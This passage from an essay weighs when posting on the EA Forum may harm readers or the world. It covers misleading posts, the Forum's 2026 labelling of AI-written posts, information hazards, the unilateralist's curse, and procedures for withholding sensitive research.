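Aird's reply, that a writer's incentives elsewhere may be worse, is plausible. The planners of the alignment journal complain that machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in what AI can do over long-term understanding. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. But Aird's reply applies only to people who would otherwise write for such places. A student who would have kept a private notebook, or sent drafts to two honest friends, might well be better off without the Forum's votes.

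Aird knew the incentive to write too much from his own "addiction" to the Forum, which replaced other pursuits, including becoming a better high school teacher. He said the addiction was sometimes somewhat bad for him, but more consistently neutral or good from mid-2020, when he began to manage it deliberately. He thought a mild version could help people by motivating them to write, but could also keep them posting when they had better things to do, such as finishing a PhD.

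## When can a post harm readers or the wider world?

A post can also harm people other than its author. In *Reasons for and against posting on the EA Forum*, Aird considers posts that waste readers' time or mislead them, and posts that spread true information someone could use to do harm. Readers can correct a bad argument after publication, but they can't undo the spread of dangerous information, so the two kinds of post call for different precautions.

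### Useless and misleading posts

A post may repeat ideas readers have already had, be irrelevant to any important decision, or be unclear. It may also be false or misleading, or distract people from something more useful. Aird admits that all of this happens and that some people probably don't worry about it enough. But he thinks it's more common to worry too much, because there are several ways to keep the harm small.

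Writers can reduce these harms by adding an "epistemic status", a note at the top saying how confident they are, and a clear summary so that uninterested readers can leave early. They can also show what evidence and assumptions each conclusion rests on, and get feedback before posting. Other safeguards need no effort from the writer. Less useful posts get fewer upvotes on average, so they drop off the front page sooner, and commenters can point out flaws. Tags and the search bar help people find what they want, so clutter matters less.

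This is convincing for posts that are merely obvious or irrelevant. If twenty people each give up on one after a minute, they lose twenty minutes in total, which is very little compared with what a beginner might learn by writing it. It's less convincing for false posts that look right, because misled readers may well upvote them. Comments help only if someone who knows better reads the post and replies, and earlier readers may never see the correction. An epistemic status doesn't help much either when the writer is confidently wrong. Of Aird's safeguards, feedback on a draft is probably the best protection here, since it lets a good reviewer catch the author's unnoticed mistakes before anyone relies on them.

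Aird has no data for his remark that his readers probably worry too much, but his reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose half of all potential writers worry too much and half too little, and the worriers are three times as likely to look up a list of drawbacks. Three quarters of the list's readers would then be worriers, and the other quarter would get the wrong advice. The actual share of worriers may be lower, because some people reach the list through the Forum's guide for new writers instead of looking for it.

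The people who run the site seem to agree with him that hesitation is the more common problem, though they also have their own reason to want more posts. Their *Guide to norms on the Forum* lists polish and the poster's status among the things they don't worry about. They also hold a Draft Amnesty event for "scrappy" and incomplete posts, and provide a notice warning that the text may not be fully fact-checked. Writers can usually ignore the fear that a post is obvious or a bit rough, but they should check any factual claim they suspect is wrong.

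### AI-written posts

When Aird wrote, producing a long, well-organised post took hours, which limited how many posts people published with nothing useful in them. Now someone can generate such a post in minutes. If 300 people each spend five minutes finding out that it isn't useful, they lose 25 hours in total.

The norms guide, which lists the moderators as of August 2025, allowed people to compose posts with AI and publish them under their own names. It warned that this might change, and it did on 7 May 2026. In *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, Tremlett and Francis (2026) rejected a ban on AI-written text because some writers find AI very helpful for getting their ideas across and some readers don't mind. They also rejected leaving the matter to votes. They wrote that many posts looked worth reading but contained no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth surrounded by fluff and repetition.

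The first version of the policy, which lasted eight weeks, required authors to disclose AI-generated text at the top of a post. Some people who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added disclosures they didn't need. Meanwhile, low-effort AI-generated posts opened with claims that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text.

Since 3 July, the site has instead run every new post through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and labelled posts with high enough scores "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators had already been using Pangram internally and found it "remarkably accurate". They set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text will go unlabelled. Authors can see their label by saving a draft, and can dispute it with the moderators. Comments and quick takes don't get labels.

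Moderators have also been moving more low-quality and off-topic posts to the "personal blog" category, which keeps them off the default front page but leaves them on the author's profile. This probably does more than the labels to save readers' time, because moderators judge the post itself and not how the author wrote it. Tremlett and Francis say fully AI-written text is "overwhelmingly likely" to be low-quality or off-topic. LessWrong has stricter rules. Authors there must put AI output in marked blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold.

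Several commenters objected to the Forum's policy. Vasco Grilo preferred to let karma decide, since readers can skim an empty post and move on without upvoting it. But the moderators were worried about posts that looked good on a quick reading, and some readers would have to waste time on those before votes could warn others. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that a disclosure at the top implied something was wrong, and that some writers might avoid AI even when it would improve their posts. Tremlett replied that he had partly meant to discourage AI drafting a little, and that he expected such cases to be fairly rare.

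Brad West's objection also applies to the automatic labels. If one person repeats an AI's mistaken research in their own words and another uses AI to express findings they have carefully checked, only the second post gets a label, though the first is more misleading. Nick Laing, who wanted stricter rules, mostly cared that readers know whose words they are reading. Laing was content to let karma sort good research from bad, but said votes can't show whose words a post contains. The labels help with that, but readers still have to check whether a post is true.

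Guy Raveh raised the concern that companies or governments could use AI to write convincing posts that serve their own interests, a problem that Aird's list doesn't cover. In most of his precautions for writers, Aird assumes that the author wants to inform people.

Cheng no longer trusted the community to correct itself, so she also doubted that the hands-off management of 2021 still suited the site. That is one person's judgement, and Laing had said in May that AI-generated junk didn't seem to be a big problem yet, crediting this partly to the moderators and partly to karma. So a beginner who writes and checks their own post probably still has little reason to worry about harming readers. But the site now relies more on moderators than Aird's argument suggested, and it has fewer staff than when he wrote.

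### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued ways in which spreading true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Some are trivial. Convergence Analysis' explainer *What are information hazards*, which Aird wrote in 2020, gives the example of spoiling a story by revealing its ending. Aird also warned against calling a whole field, such as biological research, an information hazard when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm.

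An attention hazard is an information hazard that arises from drawing attention to especially powerful ideas or data, even if they are already "known". For example, publishing a list of the least secure bicycle sheds in town would help thieves find them faster, even though anyone could collect the same facts by walking around. Trying to suppress information can also attract attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

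Aird writes that information hazards are often "a good reason to post on the Forum". He evidently means "not to post", because he then says he has written several things and not posted them for that reason. He has also occasionally felt that something other people posted perhaps shouldn't have been public. But he thinks some people worry about information hazards more than a particular case warrants. He calls the topic complicated, declines to give specific guidance, and tells anyone concerned to read about information hazards and the unilateralist's curse.

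*Information hazards*, a February 2020 guide that Aird helped to produce for Convergence Analysis, recommends asking how much the information could affect people and how rare it is, meaning how few others know it or are likely to discover it soon. If it would have large effects and is rare, the writer should think carefully about the risks. The guide then lists possible responses, roughly from mild to extreme, including publishing anyway, thinking more, changing how the piece presents the information, publishing only part of it, showing it to selected people, and not sharing it at all. Anyone who publishes only part should check that readers couldn't work out the rest.

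The question about rarity fits badly with Bostrom's point about attention. The guide says that widely known information, such as the possibility of nuclear weapons, is no longer worth worrying about as an information hazard. That's reasonable for something everybody knows, but people who might misuse a published fact may not have noticed it. A clear summary for a general audience, which is the sort of post Aird encourages beginners to write, could draw their attention to it. It would be better to ask how many people are paying attention to the information than whether someone has published it.

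The Forum's usual safeguards don't help much with harmful posts. Its moderators may delete "information hazards that concern us", but only a newcomer's first post is checked before publication, so people may have read or copied a later post before anyone removes it. A reader who comments to explain why a post is dangerous can make things worse by drawing more attention to it.

### The unilateralist's curse

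Even a writer who has thought carefully about a hazard may be the wrong person to decide alone whether to post about it. Suppose ten people each have the same harmful information, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and posting it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them posts it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful action is good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In their model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, one person has a 16% chance of misjudging it, but the chance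 that at least one of four people does is about 50%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased in favour of acting, because the most optimistic person decides what happens, and the most optimistic estimate is likely to be further off when there are more people.

One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin did, apparently thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

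Among other remedies, the paper suggests that people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though this may be risky if the evidence is itself the hazard, and they may still disagree afterwards. They can also adjust their own estimates by asking how good the action would look if everybody else had decided against it. In one version of the model, each person in a group of two should act only if the action looks better than neutral by about half a standard deviation of the errors in their estimates. In a group of four, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

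The third remedy is to let the group decide, even if you disagree with its decision. People can follow existing rules, hold a vote, or, if they can't contact each other, imagine how a vote would go. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

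People can also withhold too much. If any member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides, and the same formula gives the chance of blocking something good. In the table, each of the same ten people is also assumed to have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless piece dangerous.

| Who decides | Chance that someone posts a harmful piece | Chance that nobody posts a harmless piece |
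|---|---|---|
| Each person alone | 65% | almost 0 |
| A majority of the ten | about 0.01% | about 0.2% |
| All ten must agree | almost 0 | 65% |

A majority vote does very well here mainly because the errors are independent. Ten people who read the same blogs may well make the same mistake. If they always erred together, the chance of a wrong decision would be 10% under all three rules. A writer should therefore ask someone who is likely to see the matter differently, not just another friend from the same office.

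Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access presumably wouldn't have approved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that an imagined vote could include outsiders. They also concede that deferring to others makes matters worse if a group is already too reluctant to act. If Aird is right that fear keeps many people from posting, Forum users are probably already too reluctant to publish ordinary posts. So the case for deferring is strongest when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and people don't need to defer on something like a summary of the literature on cash transfers.

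### Deciding what to withhold

A commenter on the Convergence guide quoted advice that the researcher Andrew Critch gave on a 2017 podcast. Critch said that someone with a potentially dangerous idea shouldn't blog about it right away. They should take it to three trusted people who reason well about the risks, then gradually share it with more people, much as a software company tries a new feature on a few users first.

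Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more formal procedure for AI safety research. There are four levels of release:

- publish everything that can legally be public;
- publish with the sensitive details removed;
- share the sensitive material only with vetted people, such as researchers trying to replicate the result;
- announce that the material exists and why it's restricted, and release it later.

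Each restriction is decided by a committee of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert, though in organisations the internal safety team can sometimes replace the expert. The members must write down who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether removing details or limiting access would help. They must also choose a level of release and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Any omission is a reason not to approve the restriction. The members sign a public record, and anyone who objects can trigger a second review by a committee in which at least half the members are new.

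This guards against excessive secrecy better than a private decision to keep quiet, because the committee has to justify withholding something and the decision comes up for review. But the public record could itself create an attention hazard. Navaie thinks a brief entry wouldn't necessarily defeat the restriction, but Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers that someone tried to conceal an idea may conclude that it's valuable.

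A lone blogger can't convene a committee, but could write brief answers to the same questions and show them to two people, one who knows the subject and one with no stake in the post, before showing anyone the full draft. If they're unsure, waiting a few weeks usually does little harm, since the writer can still publish later but can't reliably take a post back.
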